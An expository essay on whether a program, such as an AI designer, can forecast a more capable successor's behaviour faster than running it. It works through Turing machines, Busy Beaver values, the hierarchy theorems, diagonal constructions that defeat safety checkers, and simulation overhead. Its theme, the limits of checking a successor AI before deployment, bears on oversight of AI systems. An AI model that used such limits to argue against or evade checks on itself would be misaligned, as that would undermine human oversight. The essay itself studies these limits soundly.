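# Can a system forecast a more capable successor faster than running it?

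## What would it mean to forecast a program faster than running it?

Forecasting a program means working out what it will do before it does it. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have asked which questions about programs a mechanical method can answer. As computers spread from the 1960s on, computer scientists increasingly asked how many steps and how much memory the answers require.

The question becomes practical when one program is meant to replace another. A successor is a program meant to replace or surpass its designer, usually with more computing power, a better method, or both. The designer may be a person or another program. Once the successor is finished, the designer has all of its code and must decide whether to run it, ideally after forecasting what it will do.

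The argument against foresight is short. The sure way to learn what a program does is to carry out its steps. If every other way costs about as much, then by the time the designer has an answer it has paid for the whole run, and foresight has saved nothing. (A rehearsal on an isolated computer may still be worth having, because mistakes there do less harm. But it costs a full run.)

Wolfram writes in *Consequences of models*, a note to the book *A New Kind of Science*, that one can always find out what a program will do by running it, but when the behaviour is complex, answering any given question about it may take an irreducible amount of computational work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar problem for forecasting capability in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximate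 method can get, and what resources it would need, may be to find the method and run it.

A designer can have a successor's complete code and still not know what it will do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) opens with Alan Turing's point that people wrongly assume a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. The code determines what the successor will do on a given input, but the designer still has to work it out. How much work that takes depends on what counts as a forecast and what counts as faster.

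### Programs, steps and memory

A program is a finite list of rules. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described a simple device, now called a Turing machine, which theorists still use to measure the time and space a computation takes. It has a tape of cells, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that looks at one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. Its state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. Each round of writing, moving and changing state is one step. The time of a computation is the number of steps it takes, and its space is the number of cells it uses.

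The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has a machine that adds two numbers. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, and a single 0 separates the two rows. With the states renamed A to D, these are all its rules:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | no rule | write 0, move right, go to B |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | leave the 1, move right, stay in B |
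| C | leave the 0, move right, go to D | leave the 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | no rule | write 0, move right, halt |

For 3 + 4, the tape starts as 1111011111, with the head on the leftmost 1. The machine erases that 1, walks right to the gap, fills it, walks back and erases one more. Eight ones remain, which stand for 7. The run takes 12 steps, and the head visits 6 cells. Adding any n + m takes 2n + 6 steps, whatever m is, because the head never moves past the first cell of the second number.

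The machine needs 6,000,006 steps to add 3,000,000 and 4, but a reader who understands its rules can give the result, 3,000,004, immediately. The argument against foresight therefore fails for some programs, though it could still hold for the ones a designer cares about.

A universal machine is a program that carries out the steps of another program, given that program's code and input. Turing showed how to build one in the 1936 paper. He encoded each machine's rules as a whole number. For example, a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end gets a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. A universal machine that starts with those rules on its tape prints the same sequence, but takes longer than the original because it has to look up a rule for every step it imitates. If imitating each step took 20 steps, the 12-step addition would take 240. That factor of 20 is the simulation overhead. A designer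 who traces a successor's code step by step is simulating it as a universal machine would.

Two notations compare how step counts grow with problem size. *Theory of Computation* (Bun and Poremba, 2026), used for their course at Boston University, defines f(n) = O(g(n)) to mean that, for some constant c, f(n) is at most c times g(n) from some n onward. The adding machine's 2n + 6 steps are O(n), since 2n + 6 is at most 3n once n reaches 6. The stronger statement f(n) = o(g(n)) means that this holds for every positive c, however small, so f becomes negligible beside g as n grows. For example, 2n + 6 is o(n²), since it is 26% of n² at n = 10 but only 0.2% at n = 1,000, and the percentage keeps falling toward zero.

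Both notations ignore constant factors, partly because a different machine can reduce them. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, cite a theorem that for any machine taking f(n) steps, another does the same job in εf(n) + n steps, where ε can be any positive number, however small. Halving the number of steps is therefore of little theoretical interest, though it might matter to a designer with a fixed budget.

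### What a forecast can state

The most demanding forecast gives the program's exact output, meaning every symbol it will print or every move it will make. The sum above is an example. A designer often needs much less, such as whether the program ever sends money to an outside account. "It never does" is a property of the behaviour, which is true or false of the run as a whole and leaves nearly everything else open. A forecast can also be a probability, such as a 2% chance that the program sends money to such an account.

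These can differ greatly in difficulty. The best examples come from the Busy Beaver game, in which players look for S(n), the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting when started on a blank tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves by computer that S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof required settling whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

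Running a machine can show that it halts, but showing that it never halts takes a proof. Most of the proofs replace the exact set of situations a machine reaches with a larger, simpler set, then show that no step leads out of that set and that the machine doesn't halt in any situation in it. One machine that needed its own proof, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take over 10²⁶ years to reach that point.

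Some halting machines also run too long to simulate to the end. The six-state record holder in the paper halts after more steps than a power tower of twos whose height is itself a power tower of 65,536 twos. The forecast that it halts is established, even though nobody will ever see it finish.

The forecast for Antihydra, another six-state machine, is a probability. Whether it halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8 and replaces each even x by 3x/2 and each odd x by (3x − 1)/2. The machine halts only if the sequence at some point has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Treating each number as randomly odd or even gives a probability of about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵ that this ever happens. Blanchard and colleagues had no proof either way when they wrote. They also warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict certain halting for a machine that provably never halts,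 so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption of randomness.

### Four senses of "faster"

Zwirn and Delahaye define predicting a computing machine as finding its result faster than the machine does. They exclude running the same program on a newer computer, and ask whether another machine can compute the same function in fewer steps. A method that gives a program's result in substantially fewer steps than the program takes is a shortcut, and the argument against foresight uses "faster" in this sense.

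Reducing the waiting time is different from reducing the number of steps. The computer proof of S(5) at first took about 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop. A faster calculation engine and splitting the work over 13 processor cores cut that to about 45 minutes. Similarly, a designer with better hardware than the successor will run on can get real advance warning, which is enough for some purposes, but it still has to compute the steps.

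A forecast might instead save memory, but often by taking more steps. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows the multiplication table by heart. The single-digit table has 81 entries, leaving out zero. A table for all numbers up to 999 would have 998,001, but someone who memorized it would never have to multiply within that range again. A forecaster short of memory may have to recompute what it can't store.

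A forecaster can also be faster on average over many questions, even if it is slower for the first few. Suppose that running a program takes 1,000 steps per question, while a forecaster spends 1,000,000 steps studying the program and then answers each question in 10. Over ten questions, the forecaster averages 100,010 steps each, far more than running the program, but over 100,000 questions it averages only 20. A designer who wants to know how a successor would act in a million situations therefore has more to gain from forecasting than one who asks about a single situation. In *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class*, Grandjean and Jachiet (2025) analyse a similar setup, in which the time per answer after preprocessing does not grow with the input. They remark that computer scientists use preprocessing all the time but have seldom studied its complexity.

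### How a successor can be stronger

"More capable" covers several different advantages, and they don't all cause a forecaster the same trouble.

A successor may take more steps with the same method, in which case the designer could get the same answers itself, but later. A successor may also have more memory, and then the designer may be unable to store the successor's working tape, no matter how long the designer runs.

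It may also have a better algorithm, meaning one that needs fewer steps for the same task. Bun and Poremba give the example of checking that a string consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones. Crossing off one 0 and one 1 on each sweep of the tape takes on the order of n² steps for a string of n symbols. Crossing off every other 0 and every other 1 on each sweep, and rejecting the string if an odd number of symbols is ever left, takes on the order of n log n. For 1,024 symbols, ignoring constants, the first method takes about a million steps and the second about ten thousand. No method does substantially better than the second on a single tape. With a second tape to hold a copy of the zeros, about a thousand steps are enough, but that gain comes from changing both the machine and the method.

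A successor's better algorithm is less of an obstacle to forecasting than it may seem. A designer with the successor's code can follow that algorithm instead of its own slower method, though simulating it adds overhead.

Whether the designer shares the successor's knowledge depends on where that knowledge comes from. If it is in the code, as a stored table or a search procedure that looks in the right places, the designer has it too, at least in the sense of having the file. If the successor will learn it while running, from messages or measurements that do not exist yet, no computation on the code alone can supply it. The designer can then forecast only what the successor would do if it received a given input.

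Real AI systems gain in several of these ways at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown by roughly 1.5 times a year from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Only the first two factors increase the number of steps actually run. A designer who hears that a successor has "ten times the effective compute" therefore can't tell from that figure alone how many more steps a full simulation would take.

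### Why one fixed question is too easy

No single fixed question with a definite answer has an interesting minimum forecasting time, because a program can just print the answer. For example, "print 47,176,870" gives the value of S(5) almost instantly. Zwirn and Delahaye make the general point that for a finite piece of data d, the fastest program is always something like "print d".

The program that prints the number does none of the work needed to find it. In 1989, researchers found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and it took until 2024 to prove that no five-state machine that halts runs longer.

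The trick works even for questions that nobody has answered. If one program prints "Antihydra halts" and another prints "Antihydra never halts", both are fast and one is correct, but we can't tell which. Calude, Jurgensen and Legg (2000) point out in *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets* that older textbooks relied on a version of this trick when they declared every finite set decidable by table lookup, which holds only if somebody supplies the table.

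Aaronson makes a related distinction between describing a number and knowing it. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, but nobody would call that number known. Aaronson attributes this to the lack of a known efficient method that provably produces its digits. Similarly, a successor's code and an input together determine exactly one behaviour, but the designer may have no practical way to work out what it is.

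A theory about endless families of problems is relevant even to a designer with one successor and one decision, because the designer does not start with the answer. A one-line program that prints "safe" is correct about some successors, but it gives no reason to switch on any of them. A forecast deserves trust because it comes from a method that would have printed "unsafe" if the code had been different, and such a method has to work on more than one program. Even one program with no input can raise a whole family of questions if it keeps running, since one can ask for its state after n steps for every n. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that the usual time classes don't apply to a machine with a fixed input, but one can still ask whether it has a shortcut.

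The serious question is then whether a single forecasting program, fixed in advance, can take any program p from some wide class and an input x, and state, in substantially fewer steps than p takes, what p will do on x. The forecaster can store a finite table of answers, but there are infinitely many pairs of p and x, so it has to compute the answer for nearly all of them. The time hierarchy theorem applies to forecasters of this kind. It establishes that programs allowed more steps can solve problems that cannot be solved in fewer.

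## What do the time and space hierarchy theorems prove about prediction?

The hierarchy theorems compare what programs can do with different amounts of time or memory. They concern infinite families of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this number prime?", where each question is written as a string of n zeros and ones. A program solves a family if it halts with the right answer on every string. For a time limit f(n), the class DTIME(f(n)) contains every family that some deterministic program (one that makes no random choices) solves in O(f(n)) steps.

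Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, proved that machines can compute more when their time limit rises by enough. (Goldmann, Grape and Håstad (1997), in *On Average Time Hierarchies*, report a referee's remark that G. S. Tseitin had such results in Moscow in 1956.) The machines in the 1965 paper print endless sequences of binary digits, and T(n) is the number of steps they may take to print the first n digits. If T(n)²/U(n) tends to zero as n grows, then a machine with the limit U(n) can print some sequence that no machine with the limit T(n) can. For example, if T(n) is n², any U(n) that grows faster than n⁴ is enough. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns found a faster way to simulate machines with many tapes, which reduced the requirement to U(n) growing faster than T(n) log T(n).

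*Hierarchy Theorems, Padding, Ladner's Theorem* (Bun, 2023) gives the modern form of the time hierarchy theorem. If f and g are time-constructible limits and f(n) log f(n) is o(g(n)), then DTIME(g(n)) strictly contains DTIME(f(n)). This means some family of problems can be solved by a program in O(g(n)) steps but not by any program in O(f(n)) steps. For example, f can be n² and g can be n³, because n² log n² becomes negligible beside n³. The logarithm comes from the overhead of simulating machines with any number of tapes.

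A function is time-constructible if a machine can compute its value within about that many steps, which lets a program use the function as a time limit and enforce it. Ordinary formulas such as n^1.5, n log n and 10n qualify. The theorem is false without this condition. Bun cites the Borodin–Trakhtenbrot gap theorem, which gives a function f that is not time-constructible and for which programs with 2^f(n) steps solve the same families as programs with f(n) steps.

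The space hierarchy theorem has the same form without the logarithm. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) proves that if s(n) = o(S(n)), then some family has a program that uses O(S(n)) memory cells and none that uses O(s(n)). The theorem requires S(n) to be at least log n and computable in about S(n) cells. The logarithm disappears because a universal machine needs only a constant factor more cells than the machine it simulates. So programs with n log log n cells can solve families that programs with n cells cannot, even though log log n is only about 4.3 when n is a million.

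### A machine that gives the opposite answer

Both proofs use diagonalization, which builds a program that differs from every program in a list. In the table below, each row gives one program's answers to four inputs, and the last row reverses the answers on the diagonal.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
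| Program 3 | yes | yes | **no** | no |
| Program 4 | no | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Reversed diagonal | no | yes | yes | no |

The last row differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on, so no program in the list gives those answers. Proving a hierarchy theorem also requires an actual program that produces the last row using only slightly more time than the programs in the list.

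Arora's lecture notes, *Diagonalization*, prove a simple case of the time hierarchy theorem. They show that a program can solve some family of yes-or-no questions in O(n²) steps, where n is the input length, but no program can solve it in O(n). Arora numbers all Turing machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, then defines a new machine D. D checks whether its input consists of j zeros followed by k ones. If it does, D reconstructs the rules of M_k and simulates M_k on that same input, stopping after n^1.5 steps. If M_k has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. In every other case, including when time runs out, D answers yes.

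D needs the timer because some machines on the list run for a very long time or never halt, and no method can identify all the slow ones in advance. With the timer, D takes on the order of n^1.5 log n steps, which is fewer than n² when n is large.

Suppose some machine solves the same family as D in linear time. It must be on the list. Say it is M₄₀ and takes at most 9n + 50 steps. On 20 zeros followed by 40 ones, n is 60, so M₄₀ may need 590 steps, but the timer stops the simulation after 464. D then answers yes without reaching M₄₀'s answer, and the two machines may well agree. On 61 zeros followed by 40 ones, n is 101. M₄₀ needs at most 959 steps and the timer allows 1,015, so the simulation finishes and D gives the opposite answer. M₄₀ therefore gets this input wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it solves the family.

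The same argument works for any machine that takes at most cn + d steps, as soon as n exceeds both (c + 1)² and d. The extra zeros, called padding, make n larger without changing which machine D simulates, and n^1.5 eventually exceeds any linear function. Rao (2020), in *Hierarchy Theorems*, pads the code instead. Adding redundant lines to a program doesn't change what it does, so every program has arbitrarily long versions, and a long enough version gives the simulation time to finish. Rao also concludes that programs with 2^n steps can solve a family that no program solves in n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power of n.

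The space version also needs a step limit, because a machine can loop forever within a few cells. A machine with limited memory has only finitely many configurations, and once it repeats one, it will never halt. Katz therefore stops the simulation after 2^(2S(n)) steps. By then, on a long enough input, a machine with less memory must have halted or repeated a configuration. The step counter needs only 2S(n) cells, since each added binary cell doubles the number of steps it can count.

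### What this means for a forecaster

D is a program, so a forecaster that can handle every program has to handle D. Suppose a forecaster takes any program and input and states the program's answer in O(n) steps, even when the program takes n² steps. Storing D's code permanently in the forecaster would then give a linear-time program that solves D's family. No such program exists, so the forecaster must be wrong or too slow on infinitely many inputs to D. If there were only finitely many, the right answers to them could be stored in a table, as Fortnow and Santhanam (2007) point out in *Time Hierarchies*.

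One can also build a program to defeat a particular forecaster. Suppose that, for any program, the forecaster can correctly state within 600 steps whether the program will print yes within 1,000 steps. A program that prints nothing in its 1,000 steps counts as a no.

A program C can contain a copy of the predictor and, by Kleene's recursion theorem, have access to its own code. C takes 30 steps to write out the question "does C print yes?", up to 600 to run the predictor on it, and 20 to print the opposite of the predictor's answer. It finishes by step 650, so the promise covers it. The predictor is wrong about C whether it answers yes or no, so nobody can build a predictor that keeps this promise.

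C would print the opposite of the prediction no matter how the predictor worked, whether by clever analysis of the code or by comparing the code with a million programs it had processed before.

A predictor that takes 1,200 steps avoids the contradiction. C starts running it at step 30 and reaches the 1,000-step limit before the predictor finishes, so C prints nothing and the right answer is no. The predictor can find this out by following C through all 1,000 steps, which leaves 200 steps for bookkeeping. Since C needs 50 steps of its own, the argument rules out any correct predictor guaranteed to finish within 950 steps, but it proves nothing about slower ones.

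The example also assumes that C can run its copy of the predictor at close to full speed. If C needed more than about 1.58 steps to simulate each of the predictor's steps, it would exceed its own limit and the contradiction would disappear. The strength of the bound one can prove therefore depends on the simulation overhead.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a general version for a checker that must decide whether a program performs some forbidden operation within T steps. On a random-access machine, which can reach any memory cell directly like an ordinary computer, a checker that is always right needs at least T/c steps on some program, where c is a constant and small terms are ignored. That program can be short, since its length in bits grows only logarithmically with T.

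Pérez-Acle also ran the construction with eight checkers and eight budgets T, from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulates half the budget. At T = 1,024, it returns its answer after 513 steps, and the program built against it performs the forbidden operation at step 515. The checker that simulates the whole budget, which takes T + 1 steps, was right about the program built against it every time. The other seven, including one that scans the code for the forbidden operation and one that flips a coin, were wrong about theirs at every budget.

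A similar bound holds for memory. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must use more than m − c bits, where c depends on the length of the checker's code. A designer with much less memory than its successor therefore can't run a checker that is right about every program with as much memory as the successor, no matter how long the checker runs.

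These bounds apply only to a checker that must always answer and always be right. A faster checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be useful.

### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2012) uses the same argument to explain why people feel free even if physics determines what they do. Lloyd defines a "decider" as anything that takes in a question and works out a yes or a no, with examples that include dogs and phone operating systems. Lloyd sets a time limit T and counts silence as no, so that every question gets an answer. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by time T must fight.

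Let f(d, k) be the decision of decider number d on question number k. Suppose some general method always finds f(d, k) within the time limit, and define g(k) as the opposite of f(k, k). Computing g takes hardly longer than computing f, so g is itself a decider within the time limit and has a number, which we can also call g. If the method is correct, this decider's decision on question number g is f(g, g), but by definition it is the opposite of f(g, g). This contradiction means no such method exists, and Lloyd concludes that any general way of finding out what deciders decide must sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

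The proof shows only that prediction sometimes takes too long. For each prediction method, there is at least one decider and one question on which the method takes too long, but it could be quick on all the others. In the same paper, Lloyd writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much effort as we do "on average", and that the decision process allows no short cut. The proof doesn't establish that predicting is at least as hard as deciding in the typical case.

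Lloyd's own appendix has a good counterexample. For years Lloyd and his wife went to lunch at the same restaurant. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order. Her method would have been useless for most people and most menus, but it only had to work for Lloyd at that restaurant.

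### Some program and this program

The hierarchy theorem shows that every fast forecaster gets some program wrong. But a designer wants to know whether any fast forecaster gets one particular successor right. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and the adding machine is a case where such a forecaster exists.

Even D is easy to forecast on most inputs, because it answers yes to every string that does not consist of zeros followed by ones. Of the 2¹⁰¹ strings of length 101 (about 2.5 × 10³⁰), at most 102 have that form. A forecaster that always answers yes is right about D on all the others. This is consistent with the theorem, which only implies that each fast forecaster fails on at least one input.

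Other constructions spread the hard inputs more widely, but the fraction of inputs guaranteed to be hard can still be tiny. In one that Goldmann and colleagues describe, any correct program must take the full time on a fixed fraction of the inputs, which depends on the program's length. For a 1,000-bit program, the guaranteed fraction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰², or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰².

Programs that weren't built to defeat a forecaster can be much easier to predict. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. A test that runs each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the offending programs with 24 instructions. It missed 2.9% of them with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Across all program lengths, it missed two programs at 64 steps and none from 128 steps on. These results show that the programs in the proof are far from typical,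 but the percentages don't carry over to a real successor, because random programs that perform the forbidden operation tend to do so almost immediately, while a designer can delay it for as long as they like.

A designer has no general method for finding out whether a given successor is one of the hard ones. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that no procedure can take an arbitrary machine that prints an endless sequence and decide whether some machine could print the same sequence within a given time limit T. Their proof takes any Turing machine M and a second machine that prints a sequence too hard for the limit. A third machine runs M and prints a zero for every step M takes. If M halts, the third machine switches to printing the hard sequence.

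If M never halts, the output is all zeros, which is trivial to predict. If M halts, the output differs from the hard sequence in only finitely many places, and a program can store those corrections, so the output is hard too. A procedure that could tell easy sequences from hard ones would therefore determine whether M halts, which Turing proved no general method can do. Individual cases can still be clear, such as the adding machine.

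The theorem applies to a particular successor if that successor will run any code a user supplies. Its possible inputs include D and every other program, so a forecaster that is right about the successor on every input must be right about all programs. But the designer may not care about every input, and could reasonably settle for forecasts that cover the code users are likely to supply.

A designer might also demand that the successor come with evidence, such as a short proof of good behaviour. The theorems concern forecasters that start from the code alone, and such a proof could be much quicker to check than the program is to run. No one knows whether every correct verdict has one. Pérez-Acle points out that if short, quickly checkable proofs always existed for both "performs the forbidden operation within T steps" and "does not", then every problem solvable in exponential time would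 have them too.

### Families that are hard almost everywhere

A later theorem extends the time hierarchy theorem's lower bound to nearly all inputs. Fortnow and Santhanam attribute it to *A note on almost-everywhere-complex sets and separating deterministic-time-complexity classes* (Geske, Huynh and Seiferas, 1991). For any constructible functions t and T with t log t = o(T), there is a family in DTIME(T) such that every deterministic program that solves it takes more than t steps on all but finitely many inputs. The gap between t and T is the same as in the ordinary theorem.

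One procedure for building such a family goes through the inputs in order and keeps a list of programs. For each input, it looks for the first program on the list that answers within t steps, makes the opposite answer correct, and crosses that program off. If no program answers in time, either answer can be correct.

Suppose that a program answers within t steps on infinitely many inputs. Only finitely many programs come before it on the list, and each of them can be crossed off only once. Sooner or later the program is the first on the list to answer in time, and the family then contains an input that it gets wrong. So any program that is always right must be slow on all but finitely many inputs. (Building the family this way takes far too long, because one has to replay all the earlier inputs to find out which programs are still on the list. Getting the cost down to T is the difficult part.)

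If a successor computed a family like this, its designer could not have a forecaster that is always right and usually quick. Letting the forecaster study the successor beforehand doesn't get around the ordinary theorem either. Fortnow and Santhanam state a version in which the forecaster receives a helpful string of n − log n bits for each input length n, however long the string took to prepare. For n = 1,024 that is 1,014 bits, almost as many as the input contains. Even with this help, DTIME(T) contains a family for which every program with time t gets some input wrong at every sufficiently large length.

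### Forecasters that may make mistakes

A designer might be content with a forecaster that is right 99% of the time. The almost-everywhere theorem does not rule out a fast forecaster of this kind, because it covers only programs that are always right.

Goldmann and colleagues wanted a family that is slow on most inputs and can be defined explicitly, without a complicated diagonalization. In their example, each input consists of a short string x and a long string y, and the question is whether x is hard to produce from y, meaning that no very short program prints x within a time limit T when given y. A program can settle this in slightly more than T steps by trying all the very short programs.

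There is no quick way to tell whether a string x lacks a short, fast program. Suppose each input has 1,024 bits and x takes up 10 of them, so there are 1,024 possible strings x. If some program quickly and correctly answered yes or no for enough of these strings, a short program could run it on every x, stop each run at a time limit, and print the first x that gets a yes. That x would then have a short, fast program, so the yes would be wrong. Provided that 1,024 bits is long enough for the theorem to apply, every correct program is slow on at least 98% of the inputs. "Slow" means on the order of T/(n log T) steps, so this hierarchy is less tight than the ordinary one.

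But at most 20 programs are short enough to count, and each prints at most one x for a given y. The right answer is therefore yes for at least 1,004 of the 1,024 strings. A forecaster that always prints yes is right at least 98% of the time and takes almost no time.

A theorem in Wilber's *Randomness and the density of hard problems* (1983) rules out this kind of easy guess. A family is random with respect to a class if every family in the class disagrees with it on half of all strings. Wilber showed that there are tight hierarchies of such families for both time and space, so a program with slightly too little time does no better on them, over all strings, than flipping a coin. He also showed that a deterministic program can print a binary sequence that no prediction algorithm within a given limit on time or memory can predict better than chance, while using only slightly more than that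 limit itself. A designer with slightly too little time to run such a program could only guess its next digit.

Fortnow and Santhanam attribute a version with explicit numbers to Goldreich and Wigderson. Let R be the smaller of T and 2^(n/2). Some family can be solved by a program in T^k steps, for a fixed constant k, but every program limited to T steps is right on less than a fraction 1/2 + 1/R of the inputs at all sufficiently large lengths. If T is n³ and a length of n = 100 is large enough for the theorem to apply, then T is a million and that fraction is 50.0001%. The gap between the two time limits is larger than in the ordinary theorem, because T^k can be far more than T.

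These results are much stronger than the original theorem, and they answer the objection that the hard inputs might be extremely rare. But they don't show that a particular successor is hard to forecast. Each proves that a suitable family exists by constructing one so that fast programs fail on it. The results apply to a chess program or a language model only if somebody can show that it computes something equally hard. The family in *On Average Time Hierarchies* has a simple definition, but it still concerns what all short programs can do in a given time, which few successors would need to compute.

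Forecasters that flip coins are harder to handle because, to contradict them all, D would need a list of the randomized programs that keep their error rate low on every input, and no method can recognise all of these. According to *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025), a time hierarchy theorem for randomized programs with bounded error is known only if the programs receive one bit of advice for each input length, or if they have to answer only those inputs on which their error is small. Fortnow and Santhanam note that, with the one bit of advice, programs can solve more problems in n^3.141 steps than in n^3.14. Nobody had proved nearly as fine a separation without the advice.

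One can still compare randomized forecasters with deterministic programs that have enough memory. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) gives a family of problems that a deterministic program solves in O(n) memory cells, though not necessarily quickly. For every randomized or quantum multitape machine that takes o(n√(log n)) steps, the correlation between its answers and the right ones shrinks toward zero, the level of a coin flip, as n grows, even if the machine receives some advice. But the time limit is very low. For an input of a million bits, √(log n) is about 4.5, so, ignoring constants, the theorem covers forecasters that have time to read the input about four times.

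### Questions that nobody built to be hard

*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that T steps of a multitape Turing machine can be simulated in O(√(T log T)) memory cells. The best earlier simulation of these machines, from the 1970s, needed on the order of T/log T cells. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the requirement falls from about 50,000 cells to about 4,500.

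A fast program can be converted into one that uses little memory, so a family that can't be solved with few cells can't be solved in few steps either. By the space hierarchy theorem, some family needs about n cells, so it also needs on the order of n²/log n steps.

*Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) transfers bounds of this kind to finite automata, which are machines with states but no tape to write on. The problem is to decide whether any string is accepted by every automaton in a given list. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) credits Wehar with the resulting bound, that no multitape machine can solve this problem in O(L²/((log L)³(log log L)²)) steps, where L is the length of the whole list in bits. The bound in its title concerns a problem closer to what a designer would ask, which is whether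 a program with finitely many states and a stack can ever reach a particular state.

Both are questions about how programs behave, and nobody invented them to defeat a forecaster. But the bounds apply to the worst case. For example, if every automaton in a list accepts the string "0", a designer who tries that string first has the answer almost immediately.

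## How much does it cost to simulate another program?

A forecaster with no shortcut can still simulate the successor step by step. It then finishes later than the successor would have, and the simulation overhead determines how much later.

### Where the overhead comes from

Besides looking up each rule, a universal machine has to fit the original's tapes onto its own, which may be fewer.

The time needed to look up a rule depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. Salamon and Wehar (2026), in *A Different Proof of the Time Hierarchy Theorem*, keep this time short by writing copies of the program's code at equal intervals along the tape before the simulation starts, so that the head always has one nearby. Simulating each step of a program with 100 bits of code then takes on the order of 100 steps, whether the program runs for a thousand steps or a trillion.

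Having fewer tapes can slow a simulator much more. Suppose the successor has two tapes and the simulator has one. The simulator can store the two tapes as parallel tracks on its single tape and mark where each head stands. But after t steps the marks can be as much as 2t cells apart, and the simulator's head has to travel between them for every step it simulates. Simulating t steps can therefore take on the order of t² steps, a bound that Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. For some tasks, a one-tape machine can't avoid this quadratic slowdown. Checking whether a string of length n reads the same backwards takes O(n) steps on two tapes, but Hennie proved in 1965 that it takes on the order of n² steps on one.

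Hennie and Stearns showed in 1966 that a two-tape machine can simulate t steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in O(t log t) steps. Ignoring constants, simulating a million steps takes about 20 million steps with two tapes, instead of a trillion with one.

Their simulator also writes the original's tapes as tracks on one tape, but it uses the other tape as scratch space and keeps its head near a home cell. When one of the original's heads would move right, the simulator shifts that whole track one cell left, so that the next symbol arrives at the home cell. A naive shift moves every symbol on the track, which can take t steps each time, so the total is again t² steps.

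The solution is to leave gaps. Each track has zones of 2, 4, 8, 16 and more cells on either side of the home cell, and every zone starts half full. A special symbol fills the gaps, and the simulator ignores it when reading. Suppose one of the original's heads keeps moving right. The first shift uses the only symbol in the 2-cell zone on the right. On the second shift that zone is empty, so the simulator fetches two symbols from the 4-cell zone, one for the home cell and one to make the 2-cell zone half full again. The third shift needs only the 2-cell zone, but on the fourth the simulator fetches four symbols from the 8-cell zone. On the left, symbols move outward through the zones in the same pattern.

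Every second shift goes beyond the first zone, every fourth goes beyond the second, and so on. Each zone takes about twice as many steps to rearrange as the one before it, but the simulator rearranges it half as often. So rearranging each zone takes about t steps over the whole run, up to a constant factor, and a run of t steps uses only about log t zones.

Nobody knows whether the logarithm is necessary. Salamon and Wehar report that Martin Fürer removed it from the time hierarchy theorem in 1982 for machines with a fixed number of tapes. On those machines, programs can solve more problems within any time limit that grows faster than f(n) than they can within f(n). Without a fixed number of tapes, the same result seems to require a better simulation than the one from 1966. If the successor will run on the same kind of machine as the forecaster, its designer can expect the overhead to be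 a constant factor.

Simulation adds less overhead in memory than in time, because the simulator can move back and forth over the same cells without using more of them. It only needs enough room to write the original's symbols in its own alphabet. If the original has eight symbols and the simulator has two, each original cell takes three simulator cells. Ryan Williams notes in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that, up to a constant factor, what a machine can do with a given amount of memory hardly depends on whether it has tapes or registers, as long as every bit of storage is counted.

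### A program's cost is not fixed

The argument against foresight compares the forecaster with the successor as its designer wrote it. But other programs give the same outputs, and some may be faster.

Hartmanis and Stearns also proved the linear speed-up theorem, which makes constant factors negotiable. Take a machine whose tape holds zeros and ones, and pack every 80 neighbouring cells into a single cell of a new machine. The new machine needs 2⁸⁰ symbols, one for each possible block. In 80 steps, the old head can't get past the neighbouring block on either side. The new machine therefore reads three blocks, makes all the changes that the old one would have made in 80 steps, and needs at most eight steps to do it. It is ten times faster, once it has packed the input, but its rules have to cover more than 10²⁴ symbols, so nobody could build it. (A 64-bit processor uses the same idea on a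 smaller scale.)

A better method can save much more. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, starting from 0 and 1. A program that computes the fiftieth by calling itself for each of the previous two, without storing any results, makes 40,730,022,147 calls. Adding upward from 0 and 1 takes 49 additions. If a successor used the first method, a forecaster that recognised what it was computing would use the second and finish long before it.

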